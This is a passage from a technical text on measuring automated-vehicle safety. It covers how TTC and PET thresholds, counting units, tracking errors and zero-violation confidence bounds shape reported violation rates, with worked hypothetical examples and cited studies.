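Bang and colleagues counted conflicts at eight TTC limits. They used about four minutes of recordings from each of two intersections in the public dataset R-LiViT, and ten minutes from an intersection in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The table gives the number of conflicts, with the rate per 100 frames in brackets. There are five frames a second.

| TTC limit | R-LiViT intersection 2 | R-LiViT intersection 3 | Chattanooga |
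|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 192 (18.3) | 168 (14.0) | 169 (5.6) |
| 1.0 s | 406 (38.7) | 520 (43.3) | 753 (25.1) |
| 1.5 s | 597 (56.9) | 800 (66.7) | 1,190 (39.7) |
| 2.0 s | 756 (72.0) | 1,041 (86.8) | 1,553 (51.8) |
| 2.5 s | 915 (87.1) | 1,232 (102.7) | 1,944 (64.8) |
| 3.0 s | 1,082 (103.0) | 1,359 (113.3) | 2,320 (77.3) |
| 3.5 s | 1,232 (117.3) | 1,479 (123.3) | 2,595 (86.5) |
| 4.0 s | 1,353 (128.9) | 1,575 (131.3) | 2,861 (95.4) |

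The rate can exceed 100 and is not a share of encounters, because several pairs of vehicles may be in conflict in one frame, and a pair counts again in every frame that the conflict lasts.

Moving the limit from 1 to 2 seconds roughly doubles the count at all three places. Across the whole table, the count grows sevenfold at intersection 2 and seventeenfold in Chattanooga. It rises throughout, without the levelling off that might appear between dangerous and harmless encounters if traffic divided naturally into those two groups.

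Which intersection looks worse also depends on the limit, even when the same limit is applied to both. At 0.5 seconds, intersection 2 has a higher rate than intersection 3 (18.3 against 14.0), but from 1 second upwards intersection 3 has the higher rate.

Bang and colleagues defend a threshold of 1.5 seconds partly because the rate stays below 100 at every site, which means less than one conflict per frame on average. Thresholds of 1 and 2 seconds would also pass that test. The counts may also be too high, because the printed formula divides the gap by the absolute difference in speed. A car 5 metres behind another that is pulling away at 5 metres per second would get a TTC of 1 second. If the software follows the formula as printed, some of the conflicts are between vehicles that were moving apart.

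A count that hardly changes with the threshold can still be unreliable. For crossing vehicles and encounters with pedestrians or cyclists, the same system predicts PET from forecast paths. Raising the PET limit from 0.5 to 2.4 seconds adds only 7% to the count at intersection 2 and 2% in Chattanooga. Much of this stability may come from the method, which counts some cases as conflicts at any limit. The software assigns a PET of zero when it predicts that neither road user will clear the shared area within the 2.4-second forecast, and it sometimes predicts that a turning car will continue straight into other traffic.

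A freeway study shows a similar dependence on the limit. Malazizi, Sartipi and colleagues (2026), in *HIA-GAT*, trained a neural network to recognise risky moments in recordings from two Californian freeways, I-80 and US-101. They first had to decide which moments were risky, and did so in nine ways:

| Indicator | Limits used |
|---|---|
| TTC alone | 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 s |
| PET alone, for lane changes | 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 s |
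| Either TTC or PET | 0.5 or 1.0 s; 1.0 or 1.5 s; 1.5 or 2.0 s |

With a TTC limit of 0.5 seconds, about 5–14% of the frames counted as risky. With the most lenient combination, TTC below 1.5 seconds or PET below 2 seconds, the share was about 30–58%. Part of the increase comes from adding PET, which catches lane-change conflicts that TTC misses. The shares are high partly because each frame shows a whole stretch of freeway, sometimes with more than 200 vehicles, and a single pair below the limit makes the frame risky.

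Malazizi and colleagues also set a lower limit, discarding PET values below 0.2 seconds as sensor noise. That may be sensible for their recordings, but the same rule would exclude the encounter in the crossroads example where two cars cross 0.17 seconds apart, which is about as close as they can come without contact. A published threshold should include any such lower limit.

### Thresholds inferred from drivers' reactions

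If drivers start to behave differently at a certain TTC, that value might make a less arbitrary limit. Al-Haideri and colleagues looked for such a value in drone recordings of a single-lane roundabout. They treated each second of driving as a choice among nine options: slowing down, keeping speed or speeding up, combined with going left, straight or right. Their data contained 46,120 such choices, including 2,045 in which the car was on a collision course with another and TTC therefore had a value.

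The model assumes two styles of driving, routine and defensive. It is called a latent class model because nobody observes the style directly. The model infers it from the choices, and gives each driver a probability of being in the defensive class that depends on TTC:

$$P(\text{defensive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta/\text{TTC})}}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets the level of caution when there is no conflict, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drivers respond as TTC falls. For the 2,045 choices with a TTC value, the estimates are $\alpha = -1.87$ and $\beta = 3.71$. The probability reaches 50% at $\text{TTC} = -\beta/\alpha$, or about 2 seconds.

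The curve has no step, so the researchers chose several points on it as candidate thresholds. They also calculated a cut-off using extreme value theory, which models the rarest and most severe values in a dataset.

| Candidate threshold | Choices with a TTC value | All driving |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection point, where the probability changes fastest | 1.13 s | 0.83 s |
| Alertness point, the 95th percentile of TTC among mostly defensive choices | 1.95 s | 4.98 s |
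| Crossover point, where the probability is 50% | 1.99 s | 6.29 s |
| Neutral point, where the curve has nearly flattened | 7.68 s | 6.39 s |
| Statistical cut-off | 1.57 s | 1.57 s |

The candidate thresholds range from 0.83 to 7.68 seconds, and the method includes no rule for choosing among them. Some also depend on conventions, such as the 95th percentile or the slope at which a curve counts as flat. A curve of this shape always has a steepest point if the probability rises as TTC falls, so finding one does not show that drivers change their behaviour abruptly there.

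The choice of data affects the threshold as much as the choice of point. When the model includes all driving, the crossover moves from 2 to 6.29 seconds. With no conflict at all, the estimated probability of defensive driving is 13% in the smaller dataset and 43% in the full one, perhaps because drivers are always somewhat watchful at a roundabout. In the full dataset, even a slight conflict is therefore enough to raise the probability to 50%. For a version of TTC that includes acceleration, the same procedure gave a crossover of 34 seconds, which the researchers call implausible.

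They also tested whether a threshold improved the model. Adding TTC as a continuous variable clearly improved it. Replacing TTC with a yes-or-no variable for being below the threshold gave no significant evidence of improvement, which they attribute to having too few observations on one side of the threshold. The data thus support the claim that drivers respond to TTC, but not that they respond to a particular limit. In ten random subsets of the smaller dataset, the crossover stayed between 1.94 and 2.11 seconds. The estimate is therefore stable at one roundabout, but it may differ at others.

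Drivers' glance behaviour suggests a higher threshold. The Chalmers thesis reports that drivers approaching a car ahead seldom began to look away from the road once TTC fell below roughly 3 to 5 seconds (an inverse TTC of about 0.2 to 0.3 per second). That is well above what most would call a near miss. The statistical cut-off of 1.57 seconds is close to the conventional 1.5, but a match at one site is weak support for using that limit everywhere.

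### What regulations and standards fix

No common standard sets a limit for a violation rate. UN Regulation 157, which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, comes closest to setting numbers. It requires a system to minimise risk at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver could. An annex describes two computer models of such a driver, which can serve as guidance on whether a collision was preventable. The models cover cases where another car cuts in, a car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes.

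The first model uses fixed thresholds. In a cut-in, it does not respond until the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then allows 0.4 seconds for risk perception and another 0.75 seconds before braking starts, and it brakes only if TTC is below 2 seconds. Its deceleration rises to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds. The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts both cars' paths and brakes harder when the danger is greater.

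Regulation 157 uses the 2-second value to trigger braking in a simulated driver. A tester who counted every TTC below 2 seconds as a violation "under Regulation 157" would be using the value for a different purpose. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) point out in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* that the regulation also gives no source or rationale for the first model's values, although a document from the Japanese car manufacturers' association provides some background.

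The other standards mostly concern method:

| Document | What it covers | What the tester still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Approval of lane-keeping systems, with driver models for three situations | A limit for counting near misses |
| ISO 34502 | A process for testing automated vehicles in defined categories of scenario | The indicator and limit for a violation count |
| IEEE 2846 | The assumptions about other road users that a safety model should include, such as how hard a car ahead may brake | The values of those assumptions |
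| SAE J3237 | Metrics for the operational safety of automated vehicles | A limit suited to the test |

A claim that a test "follows" one of these documents therefore does not tell a reader what counted as a violation.

### How careful are the reference drivers?

The quality of a limit based on a careful driver depends on the model of that driver. Olleja and colleagues tested both models from Regulation 157 on 38 real cut-ins from a large American study of volunteers' everyday driving. Each cut-in was a near-crash that the human driver had avoided by braking. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements, removed the human driver's braking and simulated each model's response instead. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 cut-ins would have ended in a collision.

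| | First model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a collision | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and collided | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, without a collision | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the human driver, when the model braked | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The three collisions happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. In the first model, braking starts 1.15 seconds after the car reaches a fixed position, however fast the car is moving. If a car 1.8 metres wide drifts over from a lane 3.5 metres wide at 0.4 metres per second, braking starts about when the car reaches the lane marking. At 1 metre per second, the car is nearly 0.7 metres over the marking when braking starts. Human drivers usually braked before the other car had crossed the marking.

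The Fuzzy Safety Model has the opposite fault. It can react to slight sideways movements that a competent driver would ignore. In five cut-ins it braked more than 2 seconds before the human driver, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. A system judged against this model could fail for not preventing a collision that no human driver would have prevented.

The sample contains only events in which the human driver avoided a collision, so the model's three collisions against none for the humans do not show how it compares with the full range of human drivers. Comparable drivers who crashed would be in the crash records instead. The researchers also left out distracted drivers and those who steered to avoid the other car, and the result covers only cut-ins. Still, a model of a competent and careful driver should cope with situations that ordinary attentive drivers got through, and the differences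 in timing do not depend on the three collisions.

In the thesis, Olleja warns that developers may treat the models as a target and conclude that a system is good enough if it outperforms them. A violation limit derived from either model carries the same risk. A limit based on the first could let late reactions pass, and one based on the second could count normal driving as a violation.

### Choosing and reporting the limit

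No method yields a uniquely correct threshold, but the choice should at least not depend on the results. In the hypothetical test, a team that saw a lowest TTC of 1.6 seconds before choosing a limit could pick 1.5 seconds and report no violations, or 2 seconds and report some. The team should write down its main limit before the first drive, along with the indicator, the formula and any values the software will discard. A conventional limit such as 1.5 seconds is acceptable because it makes the result easier to compare with others. If the test involves high closing speeds, the team should also calculate the physical limit for those speeds. If the team adds a limit after seeing the data, it should say so.

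The team should then report the rate at several limits, including some lenient enough to produce violations. This takes almost no extra work, because the recordings already contain the lowest TTC of every sequence. The additional rates also show whether a rate of zero means that the vehicle kept well clear of other cars or that it repeatedly came close to violating the limit.

Finally, the team should measure human drivers in the same situations, with the same sensors and software. Human drivers on an easier road, or from another study with a different way of calculating TTC, would not be a fair comparison. Suppose the hypothetical team records human drivers in 36 matching sequences and obtains these results:

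| TTC limit | Test vehicle | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s (chosen in advance) | 0 of 36 (0%) | 1 of 36 (2.8%) |
| 2.0 s | 4 of 36 (11.1%) | 2 of 36 (5.6%) |
| 3.0 s | 9 of 36 (25.0%) | 9 of 36 (25.0%) |

With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, the vehicle had no violations and human drivers had some. At 2 seconds the vehicle's violation rate was twice the human rate, and at 3 seconds the rates were the same. If the team reported only the 1.5-second result, its vehicle could look safer than human drivers. But the differences amount to one or two sequences, too few to say that either drives more safely.

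## Counting violations

Two teams that agree on the indicator and the limit can still compute different violation rates from the same recordings. One may count frames while the other counts encounters, or one may leave out violations that another driver caused. Tracking errors can move an encounter's measured value across the limit. A vehicle can also have a low rate because it hardly moves.

### Frames, sequences and miles

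Suppose one of the 36 hypothetical sequences contained a violation in which TTC stayed below 1.5 seconds for 2 seconds. Each sequence lasts 20 seconds, the software computes TTC ten times a second, and the vehicle drove 60 miles to collect all 36.

| Unit | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frames of that encounter | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| Frames of all sequences | 20 of 7,200 | 0.28% |
| Sequences | 1 of 36 | 2.8% |
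| Hours of recorded encounters | 1 in 0.2 hours | 5 per hour |
| Miles driven | 1 in 60 miles | 1.7 per 100 miles |

A share of frames measures how long the danger lasted. Ten encounters that each spent 0.2 seconds below the limit would give the same 0.28%, although 28% of the sequences would contain a violation. The share also depends on when the recording starts, and cutting ten uneventful seconds from each sequence would double it to 0.56%. The 7,200 frames come from only 36 encounters, so the sample is smaller than it may look.

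A rate per mile combines the vehicle's behaviour with the traffic it meets:

$$\frac{\text{violations}}{\text{mile}} = \frac{\text{encounters}}{\text{mile}} \times \frac{\text{violations}}{\text{encounter}}.$$

The hypothetical vehicle had 0.6 encounters a mile. On a quiet motorway with 0.1 encounters a mile, the same behaviour would produce a sixth as many violations per mile. The rate per mile is useful for estimating how often violations would happen in service, but the rate per sequence is better for comparing how two vehicles behave in an encounter.

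A sequence with several road users can contain several violations. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests software that simulates the traffic around an automated vehicle. In its baseline, the surrounding road users repeated their recorded movements while the automated vehicle took a new path. At least one of them collided with the automated vehicle in 83% of scenarios, with an average of 0.98 at-fault collisions per scenario. A reader could easily mistake 0.98 for the share of scenarios with a collision, because the same results table gives collisions among the other road users as a share of time steps and wrong-way driving as a share of vehicles.

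TTC can also cross the limit more than once in an encounter. If it drops to 1.4 seconds, rises to 1.6 and drops again, counting crossings gives two violations, while counting sequences gives one. Some teams also set a minimum duration. Zhang and colleagues count wrong-way driving only if it lasts at least half a second. Applied to TTC, that rule would keep the 2-second violation in the earlier example and exclude all ten 0.2-second ones.

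Other exclusions matter less. Malazizi and colleagues ignore pairs of vehicles closing at less than 0.15 m/s. At that speed, TTC is below 1.5 seconds only if the gap is under 23 centimetres, so the rule removes little besides cars creeping forward in a queue.

### Violations that someone else caused

At a 2-second limit, the hypothetical vehicle had 4 violations in 36 sequences. Suppose the video shows that other drivers caused three of these violations by cutting in. The rate is 11.1% if the team counts all four, and 2.8% if it counts only the one its own vehicle caused.

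The higher figure depends partly on how other people drive. The lower one requires a rule for deciding who caused what. ReactSim-Bench has such a rule for collisions. Its purpose is to find out whether simulated traffic reacts sensibly when an automated vehicle does something unexpected, so it looks for fault in the simulated vehicles and not in the automated one. When the two first touch, the software decides as follows:

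- The collision does not count if the simulated vehicle has stopped, or if the automated vehicle is behind it.
- Otherwise it counts against the simulated vehicle if the automated vehicle has stopped, if the simulated vehicle's front bumper touches the automated vehicle, or if the simulated vehicle is off the road.
- Any other collision does not count.

The rule assigns fault based only on the moment of contact. In one scenario, the automated vehicle joins a main road from a ramp earlier than the recorded car did, and a simulated car behind it has to make room. Under one of the tested models, the simulated car brakes too little and hits the automated vehicle, which counts against the simulated car. That is reasonable in a test of simulated traffic. But a team using the rule to judge the automated vehicle would not fault it for forcing its way into gaps that are too small, as long as the other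 cars hit it from behind.

In some collisions, neither vehicle is judged to be at fault. If a simulated car half a length ahead of the automated vehicle drifts sideways into it while both are moving, the simulated car's front bumper never touches the automated vehicle, so the collision isn't counted.

Near misses need a different rule because there is no contact to examine. Zhang and colleagues count a simulated vehicle as risky if its TTC to the automated vehicle falls below 0.5 seconds while the automated vehicle is ahead in its path. This makes every follower responsible for the gap in front, even if the leader has just cut in. The RSS rules are fairer to the follower because fault depends on whether it responded properly once the gap had become too short.

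Leaving out violations caused by other drivers can also hide poor defensive driving. If a car cuts in and the test vehicle brakes a second later than a careful human would, the violation is still attributed to the other driver. The team should therefore publish the rate with and without these violations, state the rule it uses to exclude them, and apply the same rule to its human comparison drivers. The human drivers had 2 violations in 36 sequences at the 2-second limit. If other drivers caused both, excluding such violations from both groups lowers the test vehicle's rate from 11.1% to 2.8% and the human rate from 5.6% to zero.

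### Measurement error

Errors in the recorded trajectories carry over into every indicator. The table shows how two modest errors change the calculated TTC when the true value is 1.55 seconds, just above the limit.

| Closing speed | True gap | TTC if the measured gap is 0.5 m too short | TTC if the measured closing speed is 0.5 m/s too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 3.1 m | 1.30 s | 1.24 s |
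| 5 m/s | 7.75 m | 1.45 s | 1.41 s |
| 20 m/s | 31 m | 1.53 s | 1.51 s |

Either error creates a false violation at closing speeds of 2 and 5 m/s, but not at 20 m/s. Measurement error therefore distorts the count most in slow traffic, where a collision would usually be less severe. Errors in the other direction hide real violations in the same way.

Position errors also cause speed errors, because tracking software often calculates speed from successive positions. At ten frames a second, a jump of 10 centimetres from one frame to the next adds 1 m/s. A parked car whose recorded position jitters by that much appears to be moving, sometimes towards another car. When Liu and colleagues tested three tracking methods on video from a camera mounted on a car, all three produced many more interactions than there were, with much lower TTC values. Except in a traffic jam, interactions with a stationary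 road user influenced the TTC values more than interactions between two moving road users.

Using the lowest TTC in an encounter makes the problem worse, because the lowest value is often the one with the largest error. Suppose the true TTC stays at 1.8 seconds for two seconds, during which 20 measurements are taken, each with a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. A single measurement has a 7% chance of falling below 1.5 seconds. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 falls below 1.5 seconds is 75%. Smoothing the trajectories reduces this effect, but too much smoothing also removes real, brief drops in TTC.

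ReactSim-Bench shows roughly how common such errors are even in carefully prepared data. When the surrounding road users repeat their recorded movements, 2.25% of their time steps count as collisions with one another. Real traffic can hardly have collided that often, so most of these collisions probably come from errors in the recorded positions, sizes or headings. The best simulation model scored 2.22%, which is too close to the replay rate to count as an improvement.

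Liu's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Object Detection and Tracking Methods for Transportation Applications*, compares TTC and PET from automatic tracking with reference values at a crowded junction in Hanover, Germany. Three detection programs located the road users in roadside camera video, and the same tracking program linked each program's detections into trajectories.

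| | Reference | CenterNet2D | YOLOv8 | CenterNet3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions with TTC of 1.5 s or less | 115 | 126 | 629 | 578 |
| All interactions with a TTC value | 1,008 | 1,522 | 3,124 | 2,269 |
| Interactions with PET of 1.5 s or less | 283 | 128 | 214 | 499 |
| Root-mean-square error of TTC | | 5.3 s | 5.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Root-mean-square error of PET | | 0.7 s | 2.7 s | 0.3 s |

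The errors cover only interactions that Liu could match one to one with the reference. CenterNet3D had the fewest matches, which helps explain its low errors.

PET values were much more accurate than TTC values. Computing PET requires no speeds, and an error that shifts both trajectories equally cancels out. But the count was still inaccurate. CenterNet2D found fewer than half of the interactions with a PET of 1.5 seconds or less. It missed some altogether, and it tended to overestimate PET slightly, which can put an interaction above the limit.

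For TTC, CenterNet2D's violation count was within 10% of the true number, but its violation rate was too low, at 8.3% instead of 11.4%, because it reported 50% more interactions than there were. CenterNet3D's vehicle headings changed by an average of 56 degrees from one frame to the next, compared with 0.6 degrees in the reference. Vehicles close to each other therefore seemed to spin and overlap, which produced many false TTC values near zero.

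A count can also look right when the tracking has failed. Liu tried two of the programs on a second camera at the same junction without retraining them. YOLOv8 counted 83 interactions with a TTC of 1.5 seconds or less, fairly close to the true 104. However, 42 of the true interactions involved a car and a pedestrian, and YOLOv8 detected none of them. Both programs missed about 80% of all true interactions with a TTC value, but false or underestimated values raised their counts.

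These results come from a few minutes of video at one junction. A test vehicle with lidar, which measures distance directly, should be more accurate, but Salah and colleagues warn that a tracking system can score well on standard detection tests and still produce trajectories too unstable for counting conflicts. A team should therefore measure the error in TTC itself, for example by driving past a second car whose position it knows precisely. It should then review the video of every violation and of every sequence whose lowest TTC is within that error of the limit. In the hypothetical test, a recorded minimum of 1.6 seconds at a closing speed of 2 m/s could have been 1.35 seconds if the measured gap was half a metre too long.

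### Caution and completed manoeuvres

A vehicle can avoid coming too close to anyone in a gap by never entering it. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) presents a benchmark that scores completed manoeuvres as well as collisions. A language model reads a description of the traffic and chooses an action every half second. It has to infer whether another car at a junction intends to drive through or give way, whether a pedestrian intends to cross or is only pretending to, and whether the car in the lane intends to make room for a merge.

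Kumar also ran simple scripted drivers through 200 episodes of each situation. The table gives the share of episodes in which the vehicle reached its goal, then the share that ended in a collision.

| Scripted driver | Junction | Pedestrian | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the other road user | 89% / 11% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Always proceeds | 50% / 50% | 61% / 39% | 64% / 36% |
| Always stops | 0% / 52% | 0% / 19% | 0% / 64% |

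With the pedestrian, always stopping led to half as many collisions as always proceeding, but the vehicle never reached its goal. At the junction and in the merge, stopping did not reduce collisions, probably because the vehicle sometimes stopped in the other car's path. Under a fault rule like the one in ReactSim-Bench, a collision with a stopped vehicle counts against the other car, so a driver that always stops could have an at-fault rate near zero without ever reaching its goal.

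The language models showed a similar trade-off. DeepSeek V3.2 completed 98% of the junction episodes but only 17% of the pedestrian episodes. It ran out of time in 65% of the pedestrian episodes, braking for pedestrians who were only pretending to cross and then creeping forward without clearing the crossing. Qwen3-30B drove less cautiously and completed 71% of the pedestrian episodes, but only 83% of the junction episodes. The benchmark has just two road users and no cameras or sensors, so these scores don't predict how a real vehicle would drive. But they show that the same degree of caution can work well in one situation and badly in another.

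Fixed safety margins have the same problem. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, point out that limits strict enough for ice severely hamper driving on dry asphalt, while limits suited to dry asphalt are unsafe on ice. A developer who wants a low violation rate can always choose the strict limits.

Suppose that in the hypothetical test the vehicle rejected a usable gap in 12 of the 36 sequences and waited until the road was empty. A violation was hardly possible in those 12 sequences, but they still add to the denominator. The team should therefore report that there were no violations in the 24 sequences where the vehicle went ahead, as well as none in all 36.

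Alongside its violation rate, a study should report how many manoeuvres the vehicle completed, how long they took compared with human drivers, and how many ended in a deadlock or ran out of time. It should also report how often the safety driver took over and how often other road users braked harder than a limit set in advance. A vehicle that stops abruptly for a plastic bag may have no TTC violations with anything in front of it, yet force the driver behind to make an emergency stop.

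For the hypothetical vehicle, the reported result might then be no TTC below 1.5 seconds in 36 sequences, 24 manoeuvres completed at the first usable gap and 12 after the road had cleared, no deadlocks or takeovers, and three sequences in which a following driver braked harder than 4 m/s². This would show that the vehicle often waits and that other drivers sometimes have to brake hard behind it.

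## What zero violations in a few dozen sequences shows

Most readers of a 0% violation rate want to know what it implies for the next thousand encounters. If every encounter of the tested kind has the same unknown probability $p$ of containing a violation, and no encounter affects another, then 36 sequences without a violation rule out high values of $p$. A short calculation gives the upper limit.

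### The exact bound and the rule of three

A single sequence is clean with probability $1-p$, so $n$ sequences are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 36 sequences with no violations, the upper bound on the true violation rate is 8.0%. If the true rate were higher, a test of 36 sequences would show no violations less than one time in 20.

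The rule of three simplifies the exact formula for mental arithmetic. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, and $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is roughly $3/n$. The rule always gives a slightly higher bound than the exact formula, which is the safer direction for an error.

| Clean sequences | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
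|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 36 | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |

For 90% confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, and for 99% it becomes 4.6. The exact bounds for 36 sequences are then 6.2% and 12.0%.

The bound depends on which sequences are counted. It is 11.7% for the 24 in which the hypothetical vehicle did not wait for an empty road.

Medical researchers faced the same problem when a complication had not yet occurred in a small trial. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). The same paper cites Quigley and Revie (2011) on reliability engineering. They point out that the standard estimate, events divided by trials, is zero for any failure not yet seen,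 which makes it a poor basis for a cautious decision.

### How often a clean test happens anyway

The calculation also works in the other direction. Given a true violation rate, it shows how often 36 independent sequences would all be clean.

| True violation rate | Chance of no violation in 36 sequences |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 70% |
| 2% | 48% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 0.03% |

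A vehicle that breaks the limit in one encounter out of 20 would still pass a test of a few dozen sequences about one time in six. Vehicles with violation rates of 0.1% and 1% would both usually finish with no violations, so the test can hardly distinguish them, even though the second rate is ten times the first.

These chances apply only if the reported test is the only one the team ran. If a vehicle has a 5% violation rate, a team that runs four tests of 36 sequences each has an even chance of getting at least one with no violations, which it could then publish.

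Ruling out lower rates takes many more sequences:

| Rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Sequences needed with no violation | Sequences needed if the plan allows one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The last column matters for planning because even a good vehicle can have one violation in a long test. A vehicle with a true rate of 1% has a 45% chance of at least one violation in 59 sequences. The test would then fail to show that its rate is below 5%, even though it is. A team that wants to allow for one violation should plan for 93 sequences from the start. Extending a 59-sequence test only after a violation gives the vehicle a second chance to pass, which the 95% confidence level doesn't account for.

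Even in a very large sample, the meaning of zero violations depends on what the testers counted. Tesla's *Article 39*, a company page about its supervised driving system, reports zero safety-critical events in more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the event rate would be about 1 in 77,000 tests. But each test is an interaction with a road feature such as a traffic light, roundabout or crosswalk, which need not involve another road user, so the bound applies to passing such features and not to encounters with other road users. The human driver may also step in before an event becomes critical. The page gives an overall pass rate of "99%+", so up to about 2,300 of the tests may have gone wrong in some other way.

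### One-sided and two-sided intervals

The 8.0% bound is one-sided, because the whole 5% chance of error concerns rates that are too high. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for error at each end. With no violations the lower end is zero, and the upper end is

$$1 - 0.025^{1/n},$$

or 9.7% for 36 sequences. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares one team's one-sided bound with another's two-sided interval will see a difference that comes only from the convention. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives both for 20 trials without a failure. The one-sided bound on the failure rate is 13.9%. The two-sided lower limit on the success rate is 83.2%, which corresponds to a failure rate of 16.8%.

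The 95% confidence interval in many introductory textbooks is the observed rate $\hat p$ plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. This formula fails when there are no violations, because $\hat p$ and the margin are both zero. The resulting interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the team measured the rate perfectly.

Many recent robotics studies use the Wilson interval instead:

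$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

With no violations, the upper end of the interval simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$, which is 9.6% for 36 sequences. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports ten trials for each robot task and lists the interval for every possible result, from 0 to 10 successes. The interval is 0% to 28% for no successes and 72% to 100% for ten. A team can make such a table once for its own sample size, because the interval depends only on the count and the number of trials.

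The main alternative is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution and gives the 9.7% above. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, so it is often wider than necessary. For some true rates, the Wilson interval can contain the rate somewhat less than 95% of the time. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that counts safety violations by robots, uses the Wilson interval because it is narrower and still behaves well near 0% and 100%. With zero violations in 36 sequences, the two methods give almost the same result. The two-sided intervals in the rest of this section are 95% Wilson intervals.

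### The Bayesian answer

The confidence calculation gives the chance of seeing zero violations at each possible true rate. It doesn't account for how plausible each rate was before the test, so a 95% bound does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies below it, although it is often misread that way.

A Bayesian calculation does give a probability for the rate, but it needs a prior, which is a distribution describing what the team believed before the test. The usual choice is a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, because the update is then simple: after $n$ clean sequences, $b$ becomes $b+n$ and $a$ stays the same. The uniform prior ($a=b=1$) treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With it,

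$$P(\text{rate} > x \mid n \text{ clean}) = (1-x)^{n+1},$$

so the 95% bound is the confidence bound for one extra sequence. The Jeffreys prior ($a=b=\tfrac12$) gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%.

| Prior | Average rate after 36 clean sequences | 95% upper bound | Probability that the rate is below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.6% | 7.8% | 31% |
| Jeffreys | 1.4% | 5.2% | 61% |
| $a=1$, $b=99$ | 0.7% | 2.2% | 74% |

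The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both standard choices for someone who claims no prior knowledge of the rate. They give very different probabilities that the rate is below 1%, because 36 clean sequences contain little information about rates that low. Neither prior describes what a team believes, since both treat a rate above 50% as just as likely as one below it, and few teams would take a vehicle onto the road if they believed that.

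The third prior could suit a team that expects a rate of about 1% from earlier work. The 95% upper bound on the rate was already 3.0% before the road test, and the 36 sequences only lowered it to 2.2%, so the low bound comes mostly from the prior. A team that publishes the 2.2% should also publish the earlier evidence, so that readers who don't accept it can use another prior.

### Limits of the bound

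An upper bound of 8% is consistent with a true violation rate of 4% or 0.004%, and the test does not strongly favor either value. The bound is therefore no reason to expect violations in 8% of encounters.

The bound also assumes that the recording system detects every violation. If it detects only a share $s$, the chance of a clean record is $(1-sp)^n$, and the bound must be divided by $s$. With 80% detection, the 8.0% bound becomes 10.0%, and with 50% detection it becomes 16%. This correction can change the bound more than the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided interval, but the team needs to measure the detection rate separately to apply it.

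The result applies only to encounters like those in the test, which is one reason track tests such as those in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) set the risk level of each case. If the sequences resemble one another because they come from the same junction or afternoon, they contain less information than 36 independent ones, and the upper bound on the violation rate is too low. A bound on violations per sequence can't be converted into a bound on collisions per mile without further data, although the formulas are nearly the same.

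### Comparing two systems

Suppose the human drivers in the hypothetical comparison had two violations at the 1.5-second limit instead of one, and the test vehicle had none.

Given two violations in total, Fisher's exact test calculates the p-value, the probability that chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly between the groups. If both groups drive equally safely, each of the 72 sequences is equally likely to contain a violation. The probability that both violations fall in the human group is then 36/72 × 35/71, or 24.6%. The probability that both fall in the vehicle's group is the same, so the two-sided p-value is 0.49. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05. With zero violations by the vehicle, the human drivers would have needed six in 36 sequences, a rate of 16.7%, to meet that threshold.

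The results at the other limits are no more conclusive:

| TTC limit | Test vehicle | Human drivers | Fisher p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 0 of 36 (0% to 9.6%) | 1 of 36 (0.5% to 14.2%) | 1.0 |
| 2.0 s | 4 of 36 (4.4% to 25.3%) | 2 of 36 (1.5% to 18.1%) | 0.67 |
| 3.0 s | 9 of 36 (13.8% to 41.1%) | 9 of 36 (13.8% to 41.1%) | 1.0 |

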